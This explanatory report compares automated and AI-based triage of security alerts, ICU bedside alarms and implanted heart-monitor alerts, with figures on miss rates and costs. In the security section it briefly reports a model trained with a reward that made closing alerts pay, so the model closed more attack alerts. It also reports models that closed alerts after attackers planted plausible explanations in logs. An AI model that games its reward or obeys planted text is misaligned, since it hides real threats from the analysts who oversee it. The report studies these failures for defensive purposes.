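| Self-Consistency | Runs three separate ReAct investigations and takes a majority vote | 122 | 54.2% |
| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then writes and answers questions to check its verdict | 158 | 70.2% |

The simplest approach missed the fewest attacks and was the cheapest, using about 5,100 tokens per alert (tokens are the word fragments that providers charge for). Chain-of-Verification missed the most attacks and used about 33,400 tokens per alert.

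The agents often missed different alerts. All five closed 26 of the attack alerts, but at least one escalated each of the other 199. A layer that ran all five and escalated whenever any of them did would have had a miss rate of 11.6%, but it would also have escalated 143 harmless alerts, for a review load of 27.4%. A majority vote is therefore a poor way to combine several investigations of the same alert when missed attacks are the main worry.

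### Why the agents closed real attacks

The agents often treated an empty search result as evidence that an alert was harmless. Tsegai and colleagues analysed the transcripts of all 6,235 investigations. ReAct closed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. Four of the five approaches closed at least 88% of attack alerts after finding nothing.

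An empty result shows only that one search found nothing. Suppose an attacker looks for hidden directories by requesting thousands of different web addresses, each once. An agent that searches for one of those addresses will find only the request that raised the alert. A search for the machine that sent the request could reveal the others.

Most alerts are harmless, so closing one after an empty search is usually right. Across the five approaches, 1,148 investigations found no records and ended with the agent closing the alert. The alert was harmless in 937 of them and related to the attack in the other 211 (18.4%). Attack alerts made up 18.0% of the whole sample, so an alert closed after an empty search was no less likely to be part of an attack than one picked at random.

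Longer investigations didn't reliably fix this. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when every search returned something, but only 11.9% after two empty results. Some of that gap may arise because alerts that leave few traces elsewhere are harder to judge. Still, of the 120 attack alerts for which both ReAct and Direct-Prompt found records, ReAct escalated 79 and Direct-Prompt escalated 85. ReAct did worse overall partly because it more often found no records.

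Asking an agent to review its own work made the verdicts worse. Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts, correcting 16 errors and introducing 79. In 74 of those changes, the agent reinterpreted records it had already read without retrieving new ones. Self-Refine's needless escalations rose from 8 to 65. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 errors and introduced 132, and the number of attack alerts it caught fell from 121 to 67.

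The agents also ran about as many searches before closing an alert as before escalating one, although an analyst will look again at an escalated alert and perhaps never at a closed one. Four of the five approaches had fewer successful searches before closing. ReAct, for example, averaged 0.92 before closing an alert and 1.24 before escalating one.

### AIDA's stricter requirement for closing

Tsegai and colleagues then designed an agent system, AIDA, to avoid these errors. It divides the work among four roles:

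- **Strategist:** This model decides what to search for, then commits to a verdict and cites its evidence. It can make five searches per round.
- **Executor:** This is ordinary software that runs the searches. It records a search with no matches separately from a search that failed.
- **Adversary:** This model looks for evidence that contradicts the verdict and for evidence that is still missing. It doesn't see the Strategist's private reasoning.
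- **Judge:** This model makes the final decision or orders another round of searches, up to a limit of three rounds.

A shared record keeps every search, verdict and objection in order, and later entries can't overwrite earlier ones.

The Judge needs concrete evidence of malicious activity to escalate an alert. It can close one if there is evidence that the activity was harmless or if the investigation was complete enough to justify closing. Under its instructions, finding no other suspicious events isn't enough by itself to close an alert. A scan may leave no sign of an attack except the contents of the alert, such as the name of the attacker's tool.

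One alert was for a successful mail login. The Strategist found seven logins to the same account within three minutes and classified them as an attack because they came too quickly for a person. The Adversary objected that there were no failed logins or connections from outside the company, and that a mail program reconnecting would leave the same records. The Judge correctly closed the alert.

This reasoning would be less safe if an attacker had stolen the user's password and was working from an infected computer inside the company, because those logins would also succeed and come from an internal address. ALERT-BENCH can't show whether AIDA would recognise such an attacker, because all 433 mail-login alerts in the sample were harmless.

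### What produced AIDA's results

AIDA closed 7 of the 225 attack alerts, a miss rate of 3.1%, and needlessly escalated 12 of the 1,022 harmless ones. Its review load was 18.4%, mainly because 18% of the sample came from the attack. An investigation took 12.7 seconds on average and cost about 11 cents.

The debate between the roles explains little of the lower miss rate. The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time closing a harmless alert that the Strategist had marked for escalation. If the Strategist's verdicts had been final, AIDA would have missed the same seven attack alerts and escalated 43 harmless ones instead of 12.

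The researchers also tested AIDA without some of its roles, on a subset of 300 alerts of which 54 came from the attack. The paper's rates correspond to these counts:

| Roles in use | Attack alerts closed (of 54) | Needless escalations (of 246) | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist | 4 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary | 3 | 9 | 14,589 |
| Strategist and Judge | 2 | 4 | 15,383 |
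| All three | 4 | 1 | 36,988 |

Differences of one or two alerts could easily be chance. But the Strategist alone missed no more attack alerts than the full system and used less than a fifth of the tokens. The extra roles mostly reduced needless escalations to analysts.

Direct-Prompt used the same model and search tools as the Strategist and only slightly fewer tokens, yet it missed 40.4% of attack alerts in the full sample. The Strategist's instructions are probably an important reason for the difference. They describe closing an alert as the riskier decision, tell the agent to try different search terms, time windows or identifiers when a search returns no results, and allow it to escalate because of the alert's own contents. The researchers didn't test these instructions one by one, so it isn't clear which helped most. A team that already runs an agent could add them with little effort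 and measure the effect.

The choice of model also matters. Tsegai and colleagues ran the full system with five other models on the same 300 alerts. The number in most of the models' names is the model's size in billions of parameters, which are the values it learns in training.

| Model | Attack alerts closed (of 54) | Needless escalations (of 246) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 4 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 4 | 1 |
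| Gemma4 31B | 0 | 31 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13 | 30 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 21 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49 | 43 |

Model size is a poor guide to performance, since one of the smallest models equalled GPT-4.1 and the largest open one missed 21 attack alerts. The paper ranks the models by F1, which counts missed attacks and needless escalations equally. Gemma4 scores far below Qwen3.5 on F1, but a team that worries more about missed attacks might still prefer it, because it caught all 54 attack alerts while escalating 85 alerts in total.

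### How hard the test was

Most of the attack alerts in ALERT-BENCH were easy to separate from the harmless ones. Two detection rules for web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless alerts in the sample. A fixed rule that escalated every alert from those two and closed the rest would have missed five attack alerts, two fewer than AIDA, and escalated no harmless ones. Nobody could have written that rule without knowing which alerts were attacks, and it would work badly on a network where web errors are usually harmless. But its success on this sample shows how little the attacks varied.

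AIDA did worse on the rarer kinds of attack alert. It closed all three alerts about service scanning and one of the two about privilege escalation. Five alerts are too few to estimate a reliable rate, but an intruder who has gained higher privileges is a more serious problem than one who is still scanning a website.

A second test used another network from the same data collection, where the attack included password cracking, remote commands and data theft. Of 337 alerts, 20 came from the attack. AIDA closed one of those 20 and escalated two harmless alerts. It missed the attack alert because the Strategist searched for a web address that the attacker had requested only once. The search found nothing except the original alert, and the Adversary and Judge accepted the Strategist's verdict. Neither can run searches, so both depend on the Strategist for evidence, although the Judge can ask it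 to look again.

### AIDA's rates in a live queue

Suppose AIDA worked on the queue from the first worked example, where 10 of 10,000 daily alerts are real. If its rates stayed the same, the results would be:

- Missed real alerts: 10 × 7 ÷ 225 = 0.31 a day, or about one every three days.
- Needless escalations: 9,990 × 12 ÷ 1,022 = about 117 a day.

Analysts would receive about 127 alerts a day, and about one in 13 would be real. In the benchmark, where real alerts were far more common, 95% of the alerts that AIDA escalated came from the attack. At 11 cents for each alert processed, triage would cost about $1,100 a day.

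The rates may well differ in practice. The estimate of missed alerts is based on seven errors. Nearly all the attack alerts came from one noisy campaign, and a quieter intruder might be much harder to catch. Four detection rules produced 98% of the harmless alerts, while a company's queue may contain hundreds of kinds of alerts.

ALERT-BENCH also defines a real alert differently, counting every alert from the attack, including scans that achieved nothing. Failed attacks like these, which need no action, made up 27.4% of the Illinois alerts. At that rate, a daily queue of 10,000 alerts would contain 2,740 of them. If AIDA escalated those as readily as it did in the benchmark, analysts would receive more than 2,600 extra alerts a day. A team could avoid this by having fixed rules close blocked scans first, or by telling the agent which kinds of attack need a response.

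GPT-4.1 is also an old model by the standards of late 2026, and a newer one might miss fewer attacks.

### CORTEX and a workflow that can stay undecided

*CORTEX* describes a system tested on alerts from companies' SOCs rather than from a test network. One agent assigns each alert to one or more of seven workflows, which cover cases such as unusual cloud logins or new user accounts. Other agents gather the evidence that each workflow requires, and a final agent writes the report. The workflows have fixed criteria. For example, one escalates an alert when the same user logs in from two places more than 500 miles apart without enough time to travel between them. The system escalates an alert if any workflow does.

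CORTEX needlessly escalated 14.2% of non-actionable alerts, compared with 24.9% for a single agent with the same tools. In the live queue above, CORTEX's rate would produce about 1,400 needless escalations a day. The paper's results don't include miss rates, but the F1 scores and needless escalation rates imply about 22% for CORTEX and 31% for the single agent. CORTEX is slower, taking a median of 152 seconds per alert, compared with 45 for the single agent.

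AIDA and CORTEX were tested on very different alerts, so AIDA's much better figures don't show that it is the better system. CORTEX took its labels from analysts' decisions, and its alerts covered cloud accounts, file access and command lines. About 39% of those alerts were actionable (again calculated from the reported scores), far more than in a normal queue. Four of the seven authors work for Fluency Security, a security company.

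Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2025), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, tested a simpler workflow. The software starts with a summary of the available network logs. A language model then selects up to four prepared queries, can write one of its own, and chooses keywords to search for in the other logs. A second call to the model summarises the results, and a third either classifies the alert as malicious, benign or uncertain, or triggers one more round of investigation.

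The researchers ran each of four models 100 times on half an hour of logs from an attack and 100 times on half an hour of logs from normal activity. The imagined alert contained only the words "Suspicious behaviour". No model identified the attack in any run when given only the alert and the first summary. With the full workflow, the models identified it in 81% to 100% of runs and called it benign in at most 4%.

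GPT-5-mini identified the attack every time, but it marked the normal activity as uncertain in all 100 runs, so it would never have closed an alert. Claude 3 Haiku correctly called the normal activity benign in 89 runs and never called the attack benign. All the runs used the same two periods of logs, so these results show how consistent the models were but not how they would handle other attacks.

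### Elastic's account of its own SOC

Elastic has described how its own security team uses agents. For alerts that involve an internet address, the software first runs up to 16 fixed queries to check whether the address belongs to known company infrastructure. If any query finds a match, the software closes the alert without using a language model. For the remaining alerts, it gathers information from more than 20 sources and passes it to an agent. The agent can close an alert only if it judges the alert a "false positive" with high confidence. All other alerts become cases for specialised agents and then an analyst. According to Elastic, this reduced a 30-minute investigation to less than three minutes.

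The fixed queries need as much care as any suppression rule. In Elastic's published example, the software closes an alert if, in the last 24 hours, the login service Okta has rated a sign-on from the same internet address as low risk. The query doesn't compare the users or check that the sign-on succeeded. If many employees share an office address, an ordinary login by one could close an alert about an intruder using another's account from that address.

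Cost is one reason to run such queries first. In *Inside Elastic InfoSec's agentic SOC*, Jewitt puts the cost of investigating a Windows alert at $0.69 with specialised agents and $3.42 with one agent that handles everything. Even at the lower price, investigating 10,000 alerts a day would cost $6,900 daily.

In a separate post, Elastic reports that the accuracy of its agents' verdicts rose from 60% to 92%. At 60%, analysts stopped reading the agents' summaries because checking them took longer than doing the work themselves. Elastic attributes the improvement to better information rather than a better model. The agents now receive the instructions for each detection rule, details about the employee, such as whether they are about to leave their job, and analysts' decisions on similar cases over the past 30 days.

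These are a vendor's figures about its own product. The 92% is the share of cases in which the agents' verdict matched the analyst's reason for closing the case, so it doesn't measure missed attacks. Analysts can see the agents' verdict before they decide, and can accept it and close the case with one click, which makes agreement more likely. The figure also leaves out alerts that the software closed without opening a case, which are the ones no person checked. The agents' instructions describe past analyst decisions as the truth, so a mistaken dismissal can influence later verdicts, much as it can with AACT.

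In the interview study *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), SOC practitioners' greatest fear about language models was that the models would miss a real threat. Most also described a gap between the safeguards they had in mind and those in place.

### A test with a late-2026 model

In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) tested Google's Gemini 4 in a simulation of a large technology company's network. The detectors raised at least one alert for 39 of the 73 attacks. An attack counted as lost if the triage layer closed all of its alerts, so that analysts never saw it.

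| Triage layer | False alerts reaching analysts per day | Detected attacks lost (of 39) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.7 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 12 |
| Gemini 4 agent with search tools | 9.3 | 9 |

The newer model and the search tools helped, but the best layer still lost 23% of the detected attacks. The answers cited only events that were in the logs, so invented evidence didn't cause these losses. Canale ran Gemini 4 at a low reasoning setting, and a slower, more expensive setting might do better. The models also closed some alerts because an attacker had written plausible explanations into the logs.

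Training a model specifically for triage can make it too willing to close alerts. Canale trained a small model by giving it points for its decisions:

| Decision | Alert is harmless | Alert is from an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Close | +1 | −1 |
| Send to review | 0 | +0.5 |

If the probability of an attack is p, closing an alert earns 1 − 2p points on average and sending it for review earns 0.5p. Closing therefore earns more whenever p is below 0.4, even though a risk close to 40% is alarmingly high for closing an alert. Before this training, the model wrongly closed 36% of alerts from types of attack it had never seen. Afterwards, it closed between 43% and 86% of them across six training runs. Canale considers the scoring a likely explanation for the increase but couldn't test it directly, and a heavier penalty for closing attacks gave mixed results.

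The safest design limited what the model could decide. Alerts with a risk score of 0.9 or more went straight to analysts, as did certain rare and severe ones. The model could close the others only if it reported at least 90% confidence. Canale also improved the detection stage, so each attack tended to raise several alerts. In three simulated networks the detectors found 127 attacks, and 102 of them would have reached analysts whatever the model decided. Gemini 4 missed none of the other 25 and reduced false alerts from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. It closed 109 alerts that contained signs of an attack, but another alert from the same attack always stayed open. When Canale repeated the test on three new simulated networks, the model missed four attacks.

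## Reducing bedside and ward alarms in hospitals

Most bedside alarms sound when a vital sign crosses a fixed limit. Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues (2018), in *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates*, studied an intensive-care unit whose monitors by default sounded an alarm when the heart rate rose above 120 beats a minute or fell below 50. They also sounded an alarm when oxygen saturation, the share of haemoglobin that carries oxygen, fell below 88%. Such limits apply to every patient until someone changes them, so a patient whose heart beats fast after an operation can set off the same alarm repeatedly without needing treatment.

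Movement and poor contact cause many false alarms. An electrode that shifts on the skin disturbs the heart trace, and Lehman, Moody and colleagues (2023) warn in *VTaC* that such noise can look almost the same as ventricular tachycardia. An oxygen sensor can come loose, and flushing an arterial line distorts the pressure signal. Monitors are also designed to be very sensitive so that they don't miss a life-threatening rhythm, according to *A contrastive learning approach for ICU false arrhythmia alarm reduction*. The American standard for heart monitors allows only 10 seconds between the start of an event and the alarm, which leaves little time to check the signal.

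A hospital can reduce alarms by adjusting the limits, adding a delay, sending alarms somewhere other than the patient's room, or letting a model silence them.

### Limits that suit the patient

Philips sells software called Alarm Advisor that prompts nurses to reconsider an alarm's limit. In the unit that Ruppel and colleagues studied, a message appeared when a nurse silenced an alarm at the bedside if staff had silenced the same alarm five times in 30 minutes or the patient had spent more than 20% of that time beyond the limit. The nurse could then change the limit or close the message. The software never changed a setting by itself, and it didn't cover the most urgent alarms.

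The researchers compared two months before the software was introduced with two months after. The combined rate of the four kinds of alarm they analysed fell by 4.7%, from 3.82 to 3.64 per bed per hour, or about four fewer alarms per bed per day. Arterial pressure alarms fell by 15.9%, breathing-rate alarms by 11.8% and heart-rate alarms by 9.3%, but oxygen alarms hardly changed. Ruppel and colleagues point out that the unit had already lowered the oxygen alarm's limit and lengthened its delay, and that the second period was during the influenza season. Philips employed at least one of the study's authors.

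A few patients often produce many of the alarms. *Alarms Research* describes 4,104 patients who had an average of 69.7 alarms each, but a median of 28. Lehet, Lopez and colleagues used this pattern in a 2021 project on four hospital wards. Nurses got a message on their mobile phones when a patient exceeded the unit's average number of alarms per bed per day. They could then adjust that patient's alarm limits, and the total duration of alarms fell.

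Changing the default limits for a whole ward can have a much larger effect. ECRI's *Getting a Handle on Telemetry Alarms* describes a study on a telemetry unit, where patients wear heart monitors that transmit to a central station. Among other changes, the unit lowered its low heart rate limit from 50 to 45 beats per minute and raised its high limit from 120 to 130. Audible alarms fell from nearly 90,000 a week to just under 10,000. The unit's doctors had agreed to the new limits beforehand.

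### Adding a 15-second delay

A delay keeps the alarm from sounding until a problem has lasted for a set time. If the oxygen limit is 88% and the delay is 15 seconds, the reading must stay below 88% for 15 seconds before the alarm sounds.

| What happens | Without the delay | With the delay |
|---|---|---|
| The patient moves and the reading dips for 6 seconds | One false alarm | No alarm |
| Saturation really falls for 12 seconds, then recovers, ten times in an hour | Ten alarms | No alarm |
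| Saturation falls below 88% and stays there | An alarm at once | An alarm 15 seconds later |

The delay suppresses alarms for brief dips, real or not, and postpones every remaining real alarm by 15 seconds. The second row is the most worrying because repeated short dips may be a sign of trouble, and none of them would set off the alarm on its own. A separate rule that counts dips could catch this pattern.

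Wider alarm limits and short delays have produced large measured reductions in alarms. Dartmouth-Hitchcock's *Alarm Management* reports that, for patients in general care, lowering the oxygen limit from 88% to 80% cut alarms by 88%. Adding a 15-second delay cut the remaining alarms by another 71%. Together, these changes would leave about 35 of every 1,000 alarms that occurred at the old limit. After the hospital widened its pulse-rate limits, the same delay removed about 80% of the remaining pulse-rate alarms.

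Lowering the oxygen saturation alarm limit from 88% to 80% can postpone a real alarm for longer than the delay does. Suppose a patient's saturation falls by one percentage point every five seconds. It takes 40 seconds to fall from 88% to 80%, and the delay then adds 15 seconds. A hospital that counts only the delay would underestimate how late the alarm is by 40 seconds.

Hospitals can also directly measure how an alarm delay affects patients. *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* (McCauley, Schroeder and colleagues, 2021) describes a project in a Mayo Clinic newborn unit that aimed to halve the oxygen alarms that stopped by themselves, from 14 to 7 per patient per hour, partly by changing alarm limits and delays. The team also tracked how much time the babies' oxygen saturation spent in the target range of 90% to 95%. If staff responded too late to real problems,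 the babies would probably spend less time in that range, even if there were fewer alarms.

### Sending alarms out of the room

Pater, Sosa and colleagues (2020) switched off the sound on every bedside monitor in a children's heart ward and relied on notifications sent to staff (*Time series evaluation of improvement interventions to reduce alarm notifications*). A Philips summary (2026) with the same title lists the other changes, including better electrode care, new limits and delays, and rules about which staff to page first.

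Over three and a half years, initial notifications, which exclude repeats, fell from 71 to 22 per monitored bed per day. They made up 51% of all notifications at the start and 40% at the end, so the total fell from about 139 to about 55, or by 60%. The share of nurses who agreed that they could respond appropriately and quickly to alarms rose from 32% to 76%. The ward changed so many things that the effect of each one can't be determined from these results. Silencing the room also adds a risk, because a passing colleague no longer hears the alarm if a notification fails to arrive.

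Some hospitals instead send alarms to people whose main job is to watch them. Cleveland Clinic's *Centralized cardiac telemetry monitoring slashes alarm fatigue saves lives* describes an off-site team that monitored 99,048 patients over 13 months and notified nursing units 410,534 times, about four times per patient. Doctors also had to justify putting a patient on a monitor, using standard criteria.

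Software can also choose which nurse to alert. Nahid, Ahad and Inoue (2025), in *Context-Aware Alerting in Elderly Care Facilities*, combined fixed rules with a language model in a care home with 28 residents and four nurses. Over seven days, the average alarm load was 27.5% of what it would have been if every nurse had received every alert. One rule drops an alert if the nurse is too far away. A care home that used this rule would need another for residents whom no nurse can reach in time.

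### The 2015 PhysioNet challenge

The strongest measure is to let software silence alarms it classifies as false. Early methods checked whether the blood pressure signal contradicted the heart trace, as it did in the toothbrush example. *Reduction of false alarms in the intensive care unit* describes one such method, by Aboukhalil and colleagues, which silenced 59.7% of false alarms. It also silenced 9.4% of true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, but no other true alarms. Some patients still have a pulse during this rhythm, so a pulse doesn't prove that the alarm is false.

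The modern version of the task comes from a public competition. *Reducing False Arrhythmia Alarms in the ICU* (Clifford, Silva and colleagues, 2015) describes its dataset of 1,250 alarms for five life-threatening heart rhythms, collected from four hospitals in the United States and Europe. Competitors received 750 of the alarms, and the organisers kept the other 500 hidden for scoring. Of the 28 papers on false arrhythmia alarms that Chromik and colleagues found for their review, 20 came from this competition.

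The organisers scored each entry with this formula:

Score = (TP + TN) ÷ (TP + TN + FP + 5 × FN)

TP is the number of true alarms that still sound, TN is the number of false alarms that the software silences, FP is the number of false alarms that still sound, and FN is the number of true alarms that the software silences. Without the 5, the formula would give ordinary accuracy. The 5 makes a silenced true alarm lower the score more than a false alarm that sounds, because silencing a true alarm can leave a patient without help, while a false alarm wastes a nurse's time.

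Take 100 alarms, of which 30 are true:

| What the software silences | Accuracy | Challenge score |
|---|---|---|
| 60 false alarms and no true ones | 90% | 90.0% |
| 60 false alarms and 3 true ones | 87% | 77.7% |
| Nothing | 30% | 30.0% |
| Everything | 70% | 31.8% |

The penalty for three silenced true alarms is heavy, but software that silences everything still scores slightly better than software that does nothing, a ranking no hospital would accept. The penalty is also smaller than it looks. At a score of about 80%, silencing one more true alarm lowers the score roughly 4.2 times as much as letting one more false alarm sound. Whether that is enough depends on how much harm a silenced alarm does, which the challenge did not measure because entries were scored on labelled recordings rather than patient outcomes.

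The competition had two events. In one, the software had to decide as soon as the alarm sounded, and in the other it could use 30 more seconds of data. The winning scores were 81.39 and 85.04, respectively. *Machine Learning and Decision Support in Critical Care* reports that the winners silenced 88% of false alarms and 8% of true ones in real time. With the extra 30 seconds, they silenced 80% of false alarms and only 1% of true ones, but 30 seconds is a long delay if the patient's heart has stopped.

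The organisers also chose alarms at least five minutes apart and limited the number from each patient. They didn't want software to learn from a patient's earlier alarms, because a mistake about one alarm could then carry over to the next, as it can with AACT at Sophos.

### Ventricular tachycardia alarms in VTaC

Lehman and colleagues built a larger dataset, VTaC, for ventricular tachycardia alarms, which had been the hardest to judge. It contains 5,037 alarms from three American hospitals, of which 1,441 (28.6%) were true. At least two experts reviewed each alarm. They disagreed on 21% of the initial 5,742, and the dataset leaves out 705 that remained disputed, uncertain or unreadable. A model at the bedside would have to handle such alarms too, so results on VTaC probably somewhat overstate how well it would perform there.

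A true alarm in VTaC means five or more ventricular beats in a row at over 100 a minute, which may not need treatment. Lehman and colleagues acknowledge that the recordings come without detailed clinical information, so researchers can't tell which of the silenced alarms mattered. *Ventricular tachycardia and in hospital mortality* (2023) covered 5,679 intensive-care patients and found a higher 30-day death rate among those with expert-confirmed ventricular tachycardia, but not among those with an alert from the ordinary bedside monitor. The rhythm may simply be more common in sicker patients, so this finding doesn't show that silencing a true alarm causes deaths.

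Khanolkar, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Role of a Deep‐Learning Based Convolutional Neural Network Model*, trained a network to recognise patterns in the 10 seconds of signals before each alarm. It classified 83.22% of 763 test alarms correctly, whereas silencing all of them would have been correct 70% of the time. The network let 176 of the 227 true alarms sound, a sensitivity of 77.53%, and silenced the other 51 (about 22%). It also silenced 459 of the 536 false alarms, so one in ten of the alarms it silenced was true.

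These counts give a score of 65.7% on the challenge formula. A rule-based method from 2015 scored 67.3%, but on a different test set, VTaC's standard one. Khanolkar and colleagues chose the cut-off that gave the best F1, which counts both kinds of error equally. A lower cut-off would have silenced fewer true alarms but left more false ones.

In *Physics-Informed Deep Learning for False Ventricular Tachycardia Alarm Reduction in the ICU*, Papastathopoulos-Katsaros, Stavrianidi and Liu report a challenge score of 85.08, up from a previous best of 80.08. They trained their model to reconstruct the blood pressure signal using a simple physical model of the arteries, which discouraged it from relying on noise in the heart trace. Its worst failures came when the pulse signal from the oxygen sensor was corrupted.

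A score like this doesn't show how many true alarms a model silences. The standard test set has 137 true alarms and 345 false ones. A model that silences no true alarms and lets 72 false ones sound would score 85%, and so would one that silences 10 true alarms and lets 28 false ones sound. The first model is much safer, though nurses might well prefer the second because it produces fewer false alarms.

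Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, instead started by setting a limit on errors. Their software keeps alarms that are probably true, silences those that are very unlikely to be true, and defers the rest for review. They accepted a cut-off for silencing only if labelled data showed, with 95% confidence, that at most 5% of the silenced alarms would be true. Trying many cut-offs will probably turn up one that looks good by luck, so they required stronger evidence for each cut-off the more of them they tried.

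On the standard test set, the software silenced 74.8% of false alarms and 1.5% of true ones, averaged over three training runs. In the worst run, it silenced 3 of the 137 true alarms. A deferred alarm would have to sound at the bedside, because a nurse can't review it an hour later. About 222 of the 482 alarms would still sound, and 61% of those would be true, up from 28%.

| Method | False alarms silenced | True alarms silenced per 100 |
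|---|---|---|
| 2015 winners, in real time | 88% | 8 |
| 2015 winners, 30 seconds later | 80% | 1 |
| Khanolkar and colleagues | 86% | 22 |
| Syed and Yasaei | 75% | 1.5 |

The 2015 figures cover five rhythms and the others cover only ventricular tachycardia, so the table can't rank the methods exactly.

Syed and Yasaei's 5% limit applies to the share of silenced alarms that are true (M ÷ C in the earlier notation), not to the miss rate, and the two can differ widely. In separate tests on all 5,037 alarms, raising the limit from 5% to 10% increased the miss rate from 2.4% to 16%. The limit also holds only on average. In those tests, 7.5% of silenced alarms were true when the patient had no usable pulse signal, compared with 2.9% when all signals were present. A hospital could avoid this by never silencing alarms when there is no usable pulse signal.

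The guarantee also needs many labelled alarms. Syed and Yasaei estimate that a 5% limit requires between 500 and 2,000 if the researchers try 59 cut-offs, and a 2% limit requires 2,000 or more.

### Which studies measured harm

*The Clinical Utility of Traditional and Machine Learning Alarms (2026)*, a study at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, compared three kinds of alarm for 526 acutely ill patients who received hospital care at home. The threshold alarms used limits that the clinical teams had set. The score alarm used the National Early Warning Score, which combines several vital signs, and the machine-learning alarm looked for unusual patterns in heart rate, breathing and activity. The researchers checked the health records to see which alarms matched a change in treatment. The counts here follow from the rates they report:

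| Alarm | Alarms per 100 patient-days | Alarms that matched a change in treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 317 | 23 |
| Score | 12 | 3 |
| Machine learning | 77 | 14 |

A larger share of score and machine-learning alarms were useful, but both methods produced fewer useful alarms in total than the threshold method. The score produced about an eighth as many useful alarms. It may therefore have missed some problems, though not necessarily seven in eight, because several alarms can concern the same problem. The researchers also tested how well each method identified patients' safety events. AUROC was 0.557 for threshold alarms, 0.578 for the score and 0.656 for machine learning, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Biofourmis, a remote-monitoring company, funded the study.

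That comparison was retrospective, so it can't show whether replacing one alarm with another would have harmed anyone. Two of the deployment studies looked for harm after the alarms changed. Ruppel and colleagues reviewed deaths and resuscitations for any link to alarms and found none before or after the software was installed. But the second period had only 659 patients, so finding no cases is compatible with a true rate as high as about one in 220. Pater and colleagues monitored transfers to intensive care and how ill their patients were, and saw no change in either. According to Philips' summary, calls to the medical emergency team didn't change either. Transfers and emergency calls are indirect measures of harm, and a study of one ward is too small to rule out a rare death from a missed alarm.

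ECRI reports that the wider limits on the telemetry unit did not harm patient safety, but six weeks is a short time in which to notice harm. A project report from a children's hospital, AHRQ (2024), found that staff received fewer notifications and responded faster to simulated critical alarms. This tests the main argument for reducing alarms, that people respond better to the ones that remain.

### Why bedside models mostly advise

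Bedside models that silence alarms deal with the most dangerous ones and remove little of the noise. In the San Francisco units that Drew and colleagues studied, a perfect model for ventricular tachycardia alarms would have removed less than 1% of the audible alarms. Hospitals can remove far more without a model by changing the limits and delays on ordinary heart-rate and oxygen alarms.

The same units had 502 true ventricular tachycardia alarms in the month of the study. At the miss rates above, Syed and Yasaei's software would have silenced about 8 of them, and Khanolkar and colleagues' network about 113. Most of the silenced alarms would have been for short episodes, but a model that missed 22% of the 12 life-threatening alarms would silence two or three of those a month.

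A wrongly silenced alarm may also be impossible to correct in time. A security analyst can reopen a closed alert and may still catch the intruder, but a patient in ventricular fibrillation needs help within minutes. Nurses can also see causes of false alarms that the model can't, such as a patient brushing their teeth. Software that only advises still leaves the nurse to check the patient, but nurses may stop looking closely if its advice is nearly always right.

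Finally, the evidence for silencing comes from recordings. Syed and Yasaei state that their software isn't validated for bedside use, and a hospital would also have to satisfy alarm-system standards and regulators. Alarm Advisor avoids most of these problems by leaving every change to the nurse and excluding high-priority alarms. These restrictions also help explain why it reduced the alarms it covered by only 4.7%.

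## Filtering alerts from implanted and wearable heart monitors

Software already closes alerts from implanted heart monitors without a clinician seeing them. The monitor, also called a loop recorder, can record the heart's rhythm for up to three years. Doctors implant one to look for the cause of fainting or an unexplained stroke, because the rhythm responsible may appear only once in many months. Staff don't read the alerts straight away, so hiding one doesn't delay an emergency response, whereas hiding a bedside alert can. The main risk is a missed diagnosis. A patient may keep fainting, or may go untreated for atrial fibrillation, which makes a stroke more likely.

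Staff spend a lot of time reading the alerts. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Insertable Cardiac Monitors on Device Clinic Workflow* (Katapadi, Chelikam and colleagues, 2025) uses an earlier timing study's estimate of 11.3 minutes for each alert that needs no action.

### How AccuRhythm hides an alert

The device maker Medtronic runs a filter called AccuRhythm AI on alerts from two of its implants, the Reveal LINQ and the newer LINQ II. It handles an alert in four steps:

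1. The implant measures the time between heartbeats. On the Reveal models, it detects a pause if it senses no beat for a set time, three seconds by default. It detects atrial fibrillation if the intervals over two minutes are irregular enough.
2. The implant stores a short heart trace of the episode and sends it to Medtronic's network.
3. A neural network in the cloud classifies the episode as either false or "true/indeterminate". Medtronic trained it on more than a million heart traces that experts had labelled.
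4. The software hides the episodes classified as false and shows the rest to the clinic.

The filter judges only atrial fibrillation and pauses, so alerts for other slow or fast rhythms reach the clinic as before.

*Improved diagnostic performance of insertable cardiac monitors by an artificial intelligence-based algorithm* (Crespin, Rosier and colleagues, 2024) describes fairly simple reasons why the implant's own detection fails. Each heartbeat produces a tall spike called the R wave. If the spike becomes too small, the implant may miss some beats and report a pause while the heart is beating normally. Extra early beats can make an otherwise normal rhythm irregular enough to look like atrial fibrillation. A network that examines the shape of the whole trace can often recognise both mistakes.

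Some episodes reach the clinic whatever the network's verdict, because of bypass rules, which are fixed rules that send a class of alerts to a person. Alexander, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Use of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm to Increase Productivity*, list four kinds:

- episodes linked to symptoms
- atrial fibrillation lasting more than an hour
- infrequent pauses
- pauses detected under certain settings of the implant

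The paper doesn't define "infrequent" or name the settings, so a clinic would need to get those details from Medtronic. The first rule matters most for people who faint, since their doctors are looking for a heart trace from the moment of a faint. The third rule makes sense because a rare pause may be the only one the implant ever records, and a few extra alerts take little time to read.

Alexander and colleagues list no rule for rare, short episodes of atrial fibrillation. For example, a patient who has had an unexplained stroke might have a single 40-minute episode in a year, with no symptoms. Under the listed rules, the network's output alone determines whether anyone sees that episode.

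Running the filter in the cloud saves the implant's battery and lets Medtronic update the filter for every active implant at once, as a company executive told MedTech Dive. Patients who received their implants years ago therefore benefit from improvements, but a faulty update would also affect every active implant.

### Medtronic's own figures

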